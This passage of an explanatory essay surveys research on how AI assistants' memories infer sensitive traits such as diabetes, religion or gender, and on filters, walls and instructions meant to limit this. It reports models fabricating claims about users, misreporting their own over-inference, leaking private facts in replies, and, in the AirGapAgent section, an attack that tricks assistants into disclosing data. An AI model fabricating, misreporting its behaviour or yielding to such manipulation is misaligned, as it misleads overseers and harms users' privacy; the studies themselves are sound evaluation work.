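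In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed a larger collection of 12,112 memories from 766 people in India, Brazil, Pakistan and elsewhere. Only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them to be saved. About 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working style, but 84 memories, belonging to 46 people, were highly sensitive and covered matters such as addiction, immigration status and domestic violence. Some medical memories listed drugs and doses. More than a quarter of the users also had memories that identified somebody else, such as a child or a former partner. GPT-5 did the labelling, and Garimella describes the analysis as a first pass.

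*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) reports a much more alarming figure, with health disclosures in 41% of 7,051 memory logs. These logs also came from 766 users, probably largely the same people. Most of the disclosures were of a person's age, gender or occupation, which the researchers counted as health information when someone gave it as background to a medical question. Only 260 logs, under 4% of the total, mainly concerned symptoms or a stigmatised condition.

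Their examples are more informative than the total. ChatGPT turned passing complaints into lasting descriptions, such as a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". The cough may be gone a week later, but the note remains, so the user ends up with an inaccurate health record even though no single inference was obviously mistaken.

These studies all examined individual saved notes. OpenAI says ChatGPT can now also draw on past chats, files and connected apps, so the proportions may be quite different under the current system.

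### Claims that go beyond the evidence

An assistant has more room to guess when it writes something for a user than when it saves a short note. Sun, Zhang and Sheng (2026) measured such guessing with a test called MirageBench in *The Personalization Mirage*. They invented 150 users, each of whom revealed three facts. One was a software engineer in Seattle who had enjoyed a climbing trip and whose cat had knocked over some coffee. Twelve models then carried out six tasks for each user, such as writing a dating profile or choosing a birthday present. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, sorted the resulting 143,616 claims about the users into four classes.

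| Class | What it means | Example | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Restates what the user said | Enjoys climbing, from a remark about an amazing climbing trip | 26% |
| Reasonable | Takes one common-sense step | May be a night owl, from watching anime until 4am | 33% |
| Stereotype | Relies on a group the user belongs to | Has a modern flat, because the user is a software engineer | 11% |
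| Fabricated | Has no basis in the facts | Wants a partner who loves adventure | 31% |

Sun and colleagues count stereotyped and fabricated claims as over-inference, which goes beyond what the user's statements support. The rate ranged from 35% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 49% for the small model Qwen3-8B. It was lower for users whose profiles defied stereotypes (37%) than for users whose profiles fit them (45%).

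These are not error rates, because the judge classified each claim using only the three facts. A guess that the engineer's flat is modern counts as over-inference even if it is correct. The tasks also encouraged guessing. The researchers told the models to be "specific and personalized", and one task was to describe the user's home, which no model could do from three facts without making things up. Over-inference reached 58% on that task, compared with 27% for the birthday present. In letters of recommendation, the models often invented achievements because such letters usually contain some.

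When the researchers asked the models to list what they could infer from the facts, the judge found only 0.7% to 4.6% of the answers incorrect. This range may be more relevant than the higher figure when someone asks an assistant about a user, but less relevant when the assistant has to produce something that sounds personal.

Most of the invented users' attributes were things like pets, hobbies and taste in music, and a few, such as age and gender, were protected traits. MirageBench therefore doesn't measure how often an assistant wrongly infers that someone is ill. But every model tested inferred much more than its evidence supported when asked to personalise.

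The models' own reports of over-inference were also unreliable. Qwen3-8B flagged 13% of its claims as over-inference, while the outside judge put the rate at 49%. Kimi K2.5 flagged 58%, compared with the judge's 43%. Across the twelve models, those that reported less over-inference tended to over-infer more, although with so few models this could be chance. A regulator shouldn't accept a company's assurance that its assistant rarely over-infers if the only evidence is the assistant's own assessment.

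### Stereotypes that persist after a user states a trait

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, found that assistants sometimes infer a different trait from the one a user has stated. They ran 14,000 scripted conversations with three small open models. In some of these, the user stated a gender, race, age group or social class and then brought up foods, hobbies or character traits that people associate with a different group. For instance, one user said he was a man and then talked about designing clothes.

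The researchers used probes to track how each model represented the user. In neutral conversations, all three models generally retained what users said about themselves. When stereotypes in the conversation conflicted with what users had said, the probes showed Llama 3.1 assigning the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Stereotypes affected Gemma 2 more. When users had said they were white, its probe indicated the stereotyped group more often than the stated one.

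Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes only on users' introductions, so the probes never learned to link clothing design with women. This weakens Garg's objection that probes may only be picking up the wording of a conversation. Gemma's answers changed too. When users asked for advice or a story, it mentioned the stereotyped gender in an extra 8% to 26% of answers, but it almost never named that gender when users asked outright what theirs was.

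The models are small and old by current standards, and the study didn't cover health. Few real users mention so many stereotypes in one chat. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that Ruth could correct a wrong guess by saying once that she doesn't have diabetes, while the notes about the cooler bag and the patch stay in memory.

### How memory carries a guess forward

In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, Kaneko, Arai and Baldwin (2026) had a language model play 300 users, each with 24 attributes taken from a real respondent to a US census survey. Each user had 80 sessions with an assistant. Some assistants consulted notes on earlier sessions, and others didn't. By the later sessions, a model reading the accumulated notes could correctly infer more about the user if the assistant had been consulting those notes.

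The difference arose from ordinary helpfulness. In one case, a user mentioned changing shifts, and the assistant noted it. In a later session, the assistant assumed the user worked shifts. The user went along with this and added a detail, which the assistant also noted. More than a third of the replies written with memory carried over something from an earlier session.

Few of the values carried forward were wrong, but the wrong ones tended to persist because users often didn't correct them, and the assistant recorded them again and repeated them in its next round of guesses. Correcting a mistake also has a drawback, because a user who says "no, I'm unemployed" has disclosed their employment status.

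Refusing to discuss a trait didn't reliably keep it private. In runs where the simulated users avoided stating their attributes, users with a disability declined to discuss the subject more often than users without one. After a refusal, guesses about disability became more accurate for users who had one and less accurate for users who didn't, and the two changes differed by 21 percentage points. The gap was larger for users without citizenship (30 points) or health insurance (33 points).

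Refusing to discuss a trait can be evidence of having it, even if the user means to reveal nothing. As an invented example, suppose 10% of users have a disability, and 20% of them decline to discuss whether they have one, compared with 8% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, 20 disabled people and 72 others would decline. Someone who declines would therefore have about a 22% chance of being disabled, more than double the chance before they refused. This is a problem for any rule that relies on users to protect themselves by keeping quiet.

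Simulated users may not behave like real ones. Kaneko and colleagues also ran a pilot with eight people, whom they told not to state their attributes. For each person, more attributes first appeared in the notes during periods when memory was on. This is consistent with the simulated results, but the pilot is far too small to estimate the size of the effect.

Sun and colleagues saw wrong guesses persist in another small test, with two invented users. Over eight rounds, the number of inferred attributes in GPT-5.5's notes grew from about 19 to 125. Some growth was inevitable, because the models had been told to keep old entries unless the user contradicted them. But the researchers saw no model withdraw an inference because of a contradiction. For example, GPT-5.5 kept a note about an "urban professional lifestyle" after the user described visiting a big city for fun for the first time.

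Kaneko and colleagues largely closed the gap by instructing the assistant not to state or presuppose a user's attributes unless the user raised them. The assistant kept its notes and most of their benefit. The instruction restricts what the assistant reveals to the user but still lets it infer those attributes.

### Whether users can tell what they are revealing

People are bad at predicting what a model will infer from their words. In *Beyond PII* (2025), participants read short texts and judged which personal attributes a language model could infer from each. They did only slightly better than chance. Predicting what months of chats reveal is presumably harder, especially if the assistant can also read the user's email.

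This supports Rumbold and Wilson's premise that people share facts without realising what others can infer from them. It is another reason not to treat leaving memory on as agreement to whatever the assistant infers.

Notices can't help users if they don't appear, and when Zaman and Hoque tried ChatGPT themselves, its "memory updated" message didn't appear every time it saved something. Developers could instead show people the inferences drawn from their own histories, as Monteiro and colleagues did in their study. Users could then object to specific inferences, but the assistant would have to draw them first, so this wouldn't protect someone who wants no inference at all.

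### What mistakes mean for the three positions

A false inference can do as much damage as a true one. If an employer's assistant wrongly infers that an applicant is diabetic, she may even be less likely to complain than an applicant who has the condition, since she has little reason to suspect that she was rejected because of diabetes. Anyone who wants to correct the mistake has to discuss their health with the employer.

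For people who would ban the inference, mistakes are therefore an extra argument, and a stronger one for some groups than the average accuracy suggests. The argument doesn't automatically apply to every trait, because a model that misreads half of the women in a study may still be right about nearly all the users who mention insulin, or the reverse.

The memory studies offer more support for limiting storage and use. By Dash and colleagues' ratings, ChatGPT would have kept about 77% of its memories under a rule that let it save only what users had stated or a paraphrase of it. The rule might reduce usefulness by more than that figure suggests, since the inferred memories could be the most valuable. Sun and colleagues propose a milder rule, under which a system labels each stored item as stated, inferred from particular evidence, or generated without any. The labels would stop the system from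 treating a guess as a fact in later conversations, but they wouldn't help someone who objects to the guess being stored at all.

The case for letting assistants infer freely depends on the inferences being accurate, and none of these studies measured accuracy for illness in ordinary chats. One result from MirageBench does help that case. Models made few mistakes when asked what the facts supported, but guessed freely when writing a dating profile. The two measures differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, if an explicit question makes a model more careful, a ban that stops it from openly considering whether Ruth has diabetes could leave the careless guesses in place.

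Better accuracy wouldn't help everyone. A more accurate model would correctly infer the gender of the women whom Llama misidentified as men. That would help those who want relevant answers, but it would be worse for those who had left their gender out on purpose.

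## Why deleting a trait does not remove it

Some users deliberately leave their gender out of a chat, and some developers keep health and religion out of an assistant's memory. Leaving a trait out often fails to hide it, because other features can carry the same information. Fairness researchers call this redundant encoding. If a bank deletes race from its loan data but keeps surnames, addresses and spending habits, a model can often predict race from what is left.

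Fairness through unawareness is the practice of leaving a protected trait out of the inputs to try to make decisions fair. Most fairness researchers reject this approach, though it is appealing because someone who doesn't know a trait seems unable to act on it.

### Why researchers rejected unawareness

In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) consider advertisers who have months or years of someone's online activity. They argue that deleting the Facebook fields for a man's sex and for whether he is interested in men or women would almost certainly not hide that he is gay. An informal study in 2009 had already predicted whether men were interested in men from the sexual preferences of their male friends.

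They add that a redundant encoding can do harm even if nobody knows it exists. A bank might sincerely want to ignore race while its model rejects people for a combination of purchases that correlates with race. User controls have the same weakness. Dwork and colleagues considered letting people list the attributes a service should ignore, but warned that the user, the ad network and the advertiser might all be unaware of other features that reveal those attributes. Someone who tells an assistant to forget their religion may likewise not know what else reveals it.

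*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) briefly rejects unawareness because other features can predict the deleted trait. It proposes checking a model's results instead. Under its main test, equalized odds, a lender's approval rate must be the same for every group among borrowers who would repay, and also among those who would default. This test requires knowing each person's group, which unawareness removes from the data.

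In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Barocas and Selbst worry more about data shaped by past discrimination. Suppose a company trains a model on the decisions of managers who rarely promoted disabled employees. Deleting the disability column doesn't correct those decisions, and Barocas and Selbst say there is often no obvious way to correct them.

Deleting every feature that correlates with the trait isn't a good solution either. Barocas (2019) points out in *How Machines Learn to Discriminate* that accurate decisions often depend on these features, and that there is no obvious point at which the correlation becomes worrying.

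### Measuring what the remaining features reveal

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Call the trait A and the remaining features X. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a trait that half of people have carries exactly 1 bit. The textbook chapter *Classification* defines mutual information as

I(A; X) = H(A) + H(X) − H(A, X)

where H(A, X) is the uncertainty about both together. I(A; X) is how much uncertainty about the trait disappears, on average, when someone sees the features. It is zero only if the features and the trait are statistically independent. If it equals H(A), the features reveal the trait completely.

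Processing the features can't increase this number. Let Z be anything a computer works out from X alone, such as a summary, a score or an edited copy. The argument is:

1. The information that X and Z together hold about A can be divided up in two ways: I(A; X) + I(A; Z | X), or I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z). The vertical bar means "for someone who already knows".
2. Since Z comes from X alone, someone who already knows X learns nothing more about A from Z. So I(A; Z | X) = 0.
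3. This leaves I(A; X) = I(A; Z) + I(A; X | Z). Mutual information is never negative, so I(A; Z) can't exceed I(A; X).

This result, the data processing inequality, is partly reassuring because a language model can't get more information about Ruth's health out of her four notes than the notes contain, no matter how capable it is. If a wall actually reduced the mutual information to zero, no later step could recover the trait without another source, such as Ruth's email.

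Deleting the field that states a trait often fails to remove the trait from the data, because the other fields keep whatever information they hold about it. Processing can't create information, but a model may still combine clues scattered across those fields into an explicit guess.

### Worked example: eleven weak clues

Suppose a developer deletes a trait that has two equally common values, leaving eleven other features. Each feature matches the trait 65% of the time, and the features are independent given the trait, meaning that among people with the same trait value, knowing one feature does not help predict the others. A single feature is weak evidence, providing about 0.07 of the 1 bit needed to determine the trait.

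A majority vote of the eleven features is right if at least six of them match. The probability of this is the sum, for k from 6 to 11, of C(11, k) × 0.65ᵏ × 0.35¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k features match. The sum is about 85%. If the developer notices four of the features and deletes them too, the majority vote is right if at least four of the remaining seven match, which happens about 80% of the time.

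| Features left | How often the majority is right | Information about the trait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 0.07 bits |
| 7 | 80% | 0.36 bits |
| 11 | 85% | 0.50 bits |
| 101 | 99.9% | nearly 1 bit |

With 101 features, deleting four would make almost no difference.

The effect on individuals varies more than the averages show. When the eleven features split six to five, the majority is only 65% likely to be right. When they split eight to three or more unevenly, which happens for about 44% of people, it is at least 96% likely to be right. Deleting four features reduces that share to about 24%. The deletion protects some people quite well and others hardly at all, and none of them can easily tell which group they are in.

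The example depends heavily on how common the trait is and on whether the features are independent. If only 0.5% of people had the trait, as with type 1 diabetes in Ruth's case, an eight-to-three vote in favour would raise the probability only to about 10%. Revealing the trait would take stronger features, or more of them. If all 101 features were copies of one another, the vote would be right 65% of the time, the same as one feature alone.

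### What happens with real data

Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) predicted people's traits from their Facebook Likes in *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*. The study covered 58,466 American volunteers with an average of 170 Likes each, according to slides from the Swiss university EPFL. According to the Data Science Lab's summary, the model distinguished gay men from heterosexual men 88% of the time, African Americans from white Americans 95% of the time, and Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time.

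These percentages describe how often the model correctly distinguished the two people in a pair containing one from each group. Because gay men are a minority, the share of men it labelled gay who would actually be gay could be much lower than 88%. Most of the disease alerts discussed earlier were false for the same reason.

Medical images can reveal traits that people wouldn't expect to find in them. In 2022 a team led by the radiologist Judy Gichoya reported that computer models could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?* (Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues, 2023) reports that the models scored between 91% and 99% on the same pairwise measure. It also describes a study in which models scored up to 83% at distinguishing Black patients from white patients by their clinical notes, while more than 40 doctors couldn't do it from the same notes.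 So even if a person finds nothing revealing in a file, a model might. In a third study, however, models couldn't reliably predict race from heart ultrasounds.

The newest of these experiments used text that people had written about themselves. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict gender from profiles on four Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. The classifiers were right between 62% and 75% of the time, depending on the site and the language model that had processed the text, compared with 50% for guessing.

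This result is modest, since a whole profile was no more informative than about five of the invented clues above. The researchers also labeled users' gender by matching their display names against a list of baby names from England and Wales, so some labels may be wrong. But a profile is a short text that people write for strangers, and an assistant may have hundreds of conversations to draw on.

Facebook tried something close to unawareness in an algorithm that builds audiences for advertisers. The company removed age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school and zip code, among other things. The results didn't change very much, according to Yan, Piech and colleagues (2021), who use the case to teach students about fairness.

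It is also hard for developers to guess which features to delete. Cheng and colleagues cite a study of mortgage applications in Boston in which ordinary inputs to loan pricing predicted race better than zip codes, the standard example of a proxy for race. Prince and Schwarcz, in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data*, argue that if a trait helps to predict an outcome, removing the obvious proxies leads a model to use less obvious ones. According to *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, programmers don't agree on what a proxy for race is, and courts also struggle with the question.

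### Why more data does not always reveal more

Cheng and colleagues provide the best evidence against exaggerating this. They criticise the textbook account for assuming independent features, and say hardly anyone had tested it on large real datasets. They trained models to predict race or ethnicity using the health records of about 5.2 million American patients who had stated theirs. One model used only names and neighbourhoods. Others added progressively more of the record, up to 1,232 features, including insurance, allergies, blood pressure, diagnoses and procedures.

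The extra features raised the pairwise score, averaged over six racial and ethnic groups, only from 89.3% to 90.7%. In the invented example, going from 11 features to 101 made the vote nearly perfect, but real diagnoses and insurance plans correlate with each other and with where people live, so each adds little new information. Some groups also remained hard to identify. The model picked out only 7% of Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander patients from names and neighbourhoods.

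Unawareness still fails, because a bank that deleted race but kept names and addresses would hold most of what a model needs to predict race. But the study does show that deletion can make a trait harder to predict if the evidence is concentrated in a few features. Without names and neighbourhoods, no combination of the remaining features predicted race as well.

The result may not apply to an assistant. Cheng and colleagues studied race, which names reveal unusually well, and their features were mostly codes and measurements. A chat about medication might reveal more about an illness than a thousand such codes reveal about race. Researchers have to measure how redundant the evidence is for each trait and each kind of data separately.

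### The cost of removing everything

A developer could alter all the data until nothing in it correlates with the trait, instead of deleting particular fields. Cofone, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, proposes altering training data along these lines, because blocking information about protected groups rarely protects them. If the altered data had zero mutual information with the trait, no model could infer the trait from it. But doing so would also remove information that people want an assistant to use.

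Suppose a travel assistant books meals for 1,000 users, 100 of whom are Muslim. Of the Muslim users, 80 want halal meals, and so do 9 of the other 900. If the assistant has noted that a user wants halal meals, that user is therefore about 90% likely to be Muslim (80 out of 89), compared with 10% for a user chosen at random.

If the developer removes all information about religion before the assistant books anything, the bookings can't depend on religion, so the assistant has to order halal meals for the same share of Muslim users as of everyone else. But the correct bookings would be halal for 80% of the Muslim users and 1% of the others, so no assistant under this rule can get them all right. It would make the fewest mistakes, 79, by ordering halal meals for the 9 non-Muslim users who want them and for just one of the Muslim users who do. The other 79 Muslim users who asked for a halal meal,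 most of the minority the rule was meant to protect, would get food they can't eat.

Hardt and colleagues make the same point about lending. If one group defaults more often than another, a rule requiring equal approval rates prevents even a lender with perfect foresight from lending to exactly the people who will repay. *Classification* gives a medical example. The right medication sometimes depends on race because race correlates with an underlying cause, so requiring prescriptions to be unrelated to race could harm patients.

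Removing less of the information about a trait keeps the assistant more useful. Suppose a vegetarian meal would suit the 89 users who want halal food, and another 90 users, none of them Muslim, are vegetarians. If the assistant asks the airline for vegetarian meals for all 179, each request implies a 45% chance that the passenger is Muslim. That is half the chance implied by a request for a halal meal, but still far above 10%, and the users who wanted halal chicken would have to go without it.

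Shao and colleagues measured how much accuracy a model loses after partial removal in a different task, predicting whether readers would find a Stack Exchange answer helpful. They used concept erasure, which alters a model's internal representations to remove information about an attribute. Erasure using people's descriptions of themselves lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. The largest drop was on the mathematics site, from 61.0% to 57.1%. Guessing would be right half the time, so the model lost about a third of its advantage over guessing there.

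Complete removal also protects only the trait the developer chose. Dwork and colleagues imagine an advertiser who must show an advert equally often to people with and without HIV, but who wants to reach people with AIDS. Say 100 of 1,000 people have HIV and 20 of those have AIDS. The advertiser could show the advert to those 20 and to 180 of the 900 people without HIV. Then 20% of each group sees it, so seeing the advert is no evidence of HIV status, yet everyone with AIDS has seen it. Similarly, an assistant's data could contain no information about whether someone has a disability and still reveal which disabled users have a particular disability.

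### Filtering memories by topic

A filter that keeps health out of memory, as Claude's does by default, would probably catch Ruth's note about irritated skin under a patch. It could easily miss the other three, which look like notes about travel and food. With the invented figures used earlier, removing the note about the patch lowers the probability that she has type 1 diabetes from 64% to about 23%, which is still 46 times the average.

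Topic filters should work best when one or two explicit notes contain nearly all the evidence. If Ruth had told her assistant about her diagnosis once and otherwise talked only about films, deleting that conversation would remove almost all the evidence of it. The filters work worst for users who rely on an assistant most, because the more it stores about someone's daily life, the more likely the remaining notes are to reveal the trait.

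A filter strict enough to prevent this would also have to delete the mealtimes and the cooler bag, and the assistant would then lose most of the information that makes it useful for planning Ruth's trips. People who want to ban the inference would have to accept a much less helpful memory or find a way to stop the model from inferring the trait from notes it can see.

It doesn't follow that Ruth's assistant has inferred her diabetes. Kosinski, Gichoya and their colleagues built models to predict a trait, and trained them on people whose traits they knew. A trip planner has a different task. It can book a room with a fridge because of the cooler bag, and knowing the diagnosis might not improve the booking. The argument that models learn proxies for a trait is strongest when the trait helps with the task the developer trained the model to do. For example, disability might help to predict which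 applicants past employers hired.

A pattern in an assistant's answers also does not prove that it relies on the trait. Hardt and colleagues describe two imaginary lenders. One raises or lowers its scores using a stand-in for the protected trait, such as the languages people speak at home. The other uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay and also correlates with the trait. The cases are set up so that the scores, the repayments and the trait have exactly the same statistics for both lenders, so nobody could tell the lenders apart from those statistics alone. To learn what a model relies on, a tester has to look at what the features mean or change one cue at a time, as in the experiment on film recommendations.

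A developer can test how much information about a trait remains after a topic filter by training a separate model to predict the trait from the remaining memories. If the predictions beat guessing, the memories still contain information about the trait, and by the data processing inequality they contain at least as much as the predictions do. Poor predictions are weaker evidence that the information is gone, because a better model might predict the trait from the same memories. The test also requires some users whose traits the developer already knows, so it would be best to run it on volunteers.

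## Whether a language model can be kept from inferring

Deleting the notes that mention a trait often leaves evidence for it elsewhere in memory, so a developer who wants to stop the inference has to look at the rest of the assistant too. Information enters memory, then passes through the model's context and activations into a reply, and researchers have tried to intervene at each stage.

### Not saying, not using and not representing

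Suppose Ruth's assistant writes to a hotel without mentioning diabetes. It may still have inferred that she has diabetes and asked for a fridge for that reason. If it didn't use the trait, it would have written the same message for anyone else with a cooler bag. If it didn't represent the trait, nothing in its activations corresponded to Ruth having diabetes.

Not representing the trait is the strongest of these because, by the data processing inequality, a reply can't depend on information that the activations don't contain. A model could still represent Ruth's diabetes and write an ordinary message. Someone who wants to limit how the model uses the inference needs evidence about its answers, but banning the inference itself requires evidence about what the model represents.

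| Test | What a good result shows | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Search the replies for the trait | The model didn't say it | The replies hint at it |
| Have a second model guess the trait from the replies | The replies didn't reveal it to that guesser | The model used it in a way the guesser can't see, such as leaving out jobs |
| Compare replies with and without the evidence | The evidence didn't change those answers | It would change answers to other tasks |
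| Train probes on the activations | Those probes can't find it | A better probe could |

A bad result on the last test is also hard to interpret. Garg's work on probes suggests that a probe may pick up the wording of a conversation even when the model has inferred nothing.

### Filters on what an assistant stores

A storage filter that blocks listed topics, like Claude's, can miss a trait that emerges only from several memories together, as Ruth's does.

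In *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a test out of such cases. They invented 288 histories, each of which reveals something sensitive only when several sessions are combined. Three language models checked that no single session was enough to reveal it. For example, a user mentions an appointment date in one session and a booking code in another, and a directory entry in a third shows that the code belongs to a counselling programme at a named clinic. Even an accurate filter would find nothing to block if it judged each session separately.

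The researchers ran the histories through six memory systems and gave the resulting memories to a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, along with an ordinary task that didn't require the sensitive fact. Depending on the memory system, at least two of the model's three replies included the complete fact in 5.9% to 13.9% of cases. With the full history instead of memories, the figure was 22.9%.

LangMem had the lowest figure mostly because it had lost information. Its memories contained all the necessary details only 60% of the time, and when they did, the model disclosed the fact about as often as it did with the other systems. With no history, the model disclosed nothing, but it declined all or part of 53% of the requests. A filter can always protect more by storing less, but eventually the memory is no more useful to the user than having none.

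A developer could instead have the filter search the whole memory for revealing combinations. But to decide that Ruth's cooler bag and mealtimes are sensitive together, the filter would have to infer that they suggest diabetes, which is the inference it was meant to prevent. That might be acceptable to someone worried about what is stored, but not to someone who thinks nobody should make the inference uninvited.

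### Walls between memory and task

A wall leaves the memory alone and limits which parts of it reach a task. The best-known design comes from Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *AirGapAgent*. It uses two language models:

1. The user describes a task, such as booking a restaurant.
2. The first model, called the minimiser, reads the task and everything stored about the user, and picks out the information the task needs.
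3. The second model talks to the restaurant and sees only what the minimiser picked.
4. If the restaurant asks for something else, the assistant can ask the user for permission.

The minimiser never receives messages from the restaurant, so the restaurant can't trick it. In one of the researchers' attacks, the other party claims that aliens have invaded and will attack Earth unless the assistant reveals everything. Under attacks of this kind, an ordinary assistant built on Google's Gemini Ultra withheld only 45% of the information it should have kept private, down from 94% without an attack. With the isolated minimiser, it withheld 97% under the same kind of attack.

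Even when nobody attacked, the wall reduced the share of appropriate questions that the assistant answered correctly from 99% to 89%, because the minimiser sometimes held back information the task needed. The wall also depended on a precise description of the task. When the researchers named only a general area, such as healthcare, protection fell from 97% to 69% on a broader set of questions. This could be a serious weakness, because real users often make vague requests.

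Protection also varied between traits. When a task didn't call for them, the minimiser always left out ethnicity, religion and sexual orientation, but it left out disabilities only 76% of the time and gender 73%. Some of the information it kept still hinted at these traits. For example, an email address made up of someone's first name and surname suggests their gender and perhaps their ethnicity. These are 2024 models, and newer ones may choose better, but even a better minimiser would keep clues that the task needs.

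An assistant that books meals as well as flights for Ruth's trip has good reason to know about her mealtimes, her unsweetened drinks and the cooler bag. The wall then blocks only the note about irritated skin, so it protects her no better than a topic filter would. The wall would work much better for a narrow task that needs none of the notes, such as booking a taxi.

Bagdasarian and colleagues tested profiles divided into fields, such as "disabilities" and "diet type", but an assistant's memory consists of loosely worded notes. A wall can keep the evidence only from the model that does the task. The minimiser still reads everything, so the wall doesn't prove that the whole system hasn't inferred a trait.

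Yang and colleagues tried three other ways of limiting what reaches the model, using two of their memory systems. Passing on only the most relevant memory stopped the disclosures completely, but the share of tasks the model completed fell from 20% to 13% on one system and from 18% to 16% on the other. Masking personal details also stopped them, but completion fell much further, to between 5% and 7%.

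The third method kept the details but replaced the names and codes that linked one memory to another. Disclosures fell from 13.9% to 5.6% on one system and from 11.1% to 1.4% on the other. Completion changed little, though the model refused more often. The method is promising for facts that depend on a shared code or name, but it would probably do less for Ruth, because her notes are all in her own memory and no code connects them.

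### Instructions to keep quiet

The easiest method is to tell the model not to share private information. In *CIMemories*, Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) tested how well models judge what to share, with and without such instructions. They gave each model the memories of 10 invented people, with about 147 facts per person, and had it write messages to landlords, doctors, employers and others. A fact that was necessary in one message could be inappropriate in another.

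The violation rate is the share of facts that a model revealed at least once where it shouldn't have, and completeness is the share of necessary facts it included. With five attempts at every message, GPT-5 had a violation rate of 25% and completeness of 57%. GPT-4o had the lowest violation rate, 15%, but included only 44% of the necessary facts. Qwen3 32B had a violation rate of 69%. In one message, a model negotiating a lease told the landlord that the user's nursing licence had been suspended.

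The violation rates are high partly because one slip in dozens of messages is enough to count. With a single attempt per message, GPT-5's rate was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. If a fact has a 1% chance of slipping into each message, the chance that it appears in at least one of 45 messages is 1 − 0.99⁴⁵, or about 36%. Counting this way makes sense for a secret, because Ruth can't take back what her landlord has read.

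Under stricter instructions, GPT-5 revealed less unnecessary information but also left out more of what the task required. The models could usually tell which kind of information a task called for, but not which details. When writing to a financial aid office, GPT-5 included 82% of the necessary financial facts, but at some point also revealed 14% of the unnecessary ones.

Reasoning before answering reduced violations in a Qwen model with little loss of completeness, so newer models may do better. But even with better models, the test would miss facts that a message only implies, because its judge counted a fact as revealed only if the message stated it completely and explicitly. For example, a request for a fridge to keep insulin in would not count as revealing diabetes.

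### What a reply gives away

Huang and colleagues designed InferPriv, their October 2026 test, to catch such hints. They invented 10 people, each with 27 ordinary memories, and added three records pointing to one of 10 sensitive attributes. The attributes were type 1 diabetes, high blood pressure, pregnancy, insomnia, irritable bowel syndrome, gout, Judaism, Islam, financial distress and low income. Each model then answered 10 routine messages on the person's behalf, mostly about travel, accommodation and meals. The researchers excluded implausible combinations, such as pregnant men, which left 950 cases.

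A second model, GPT-5.6 Luna, read only the reply and guessed the writer's private attributes. The researchers counted only cases where the reply didn't need to address anything in the sensitive records. They also repeated each case without those records and subtracted how often GPT-5.6 Luna still named the attribute. For example, if it named diabetes in 30% of cases with the records and 5% without them, the score would be 25 percentage points.

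The table shows the results with an ordinary instruction to personalise the reply, and with an added instruction not to overshare sensitive information.

| Model | Named the trait, ordinary instruction | First guess found it, ordinary instruction | Named the trait, privacy instruction | First guess found it, privacy instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 10.3% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
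| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 23.5% | 0.9% | 14.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.7% | 16.6% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 34.0% | 53.7% | 2.9% | 23.9% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 55.2% | 59.7% | 14.7% | 33.4% |

The privacy instruction helped every model. It stopped GPT-6.1 Sol from naming the trait at all, but the guesser still identified the trait on its first guess in 21.0% of cases. Having GPT-6.1 Sol reason for longer made no consistent difference. The replies revealed the trait through requests such as a low-sodium meal, a seat near a toilet or a return before sundown on Friday.

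All these figures count a case as a leak if any one of five replies gave the trait away, so the rate for a single reply is lower. If every case were equally likely to leak, 21% over five replies would mean about 5% per reply. Some cases leak more than others, so the rate per reply is somewhere between 5% and 21%.

The trait was also easy to infer from most of the records, since 24 of the 30 sensitive ones named it outright. A second test of GPT-6.1 Sol therefore used records with the name removed, and under the privacy instruction the model's first guess was still correct in 20.6% of cases. A storage filter that deleted the words "type 1 diabetes" but kept the rest of the record would have achieved almost nothing. When the memory instead stated the trait in one plain sentence, with no further detail, the figure was only 14.0%.

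Even without the name, though, the evidence was much stronger than Ruth's. One of the diabetes records listed insulin, pump supplies and a glucose monitor, so InferPriv doesn't show that a model would infer diabetes from a cooler bag and fixed mealtimes. The sensitive records did change the replies, which shows that the models used the evidence even when they didn't mention the trait. But they may not have drawn any conclusion about diabetes, since a model could go straight from "insulin" to "needs a fridge".

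Some of the gap between naming and guessing also comes from how the researchers defined naming. Under the ordinary instruction, one GPT-6.1 Sol reply asked for "a refrigerator suitable for storing insulin". This didn't count as naming diabetes because it contained none of the listed words, though most readers would find the hint obvious. On the other hand, the researchers told the guesser to look for private attributes, and a busy hotel clerk would probably notice less.

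The privacy instruction seemed to hardly affect task performance. GPT-6.1 Sol met all the task's requirements in 94.8% of cases, compared with 95.1% under the ordinary instruction. Mireshghallah and colleagues found a much clearer trade-off, but they required models to include many personal facts. InferPriv counts only needs that the memory states explicitly and the task requires, so a reply that left out a useful request for a fridge could still get full marks.

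### Training a model to hold back

Developers can also train a model to refuse or to share less. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o, which could process users' voices, described two kinds of guess about a speaker. "Ungrounded inference" meant guessing something that a voice can't establish, such as the speaker's religion or intelligence, and OpenAI trained the model to refuse. "Sensitive trait attribution" meant guessing something that a voice might reveal, such as an accent, and OpenAI trained the model to hedge its answer.

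Tests of this kind check how a model responds when someone asks it to guess. Ruth never asks her trip planner what illness she has. The planner could refuse to answer that question in every test and still pick her hotels on the assumption that she is diabetic.

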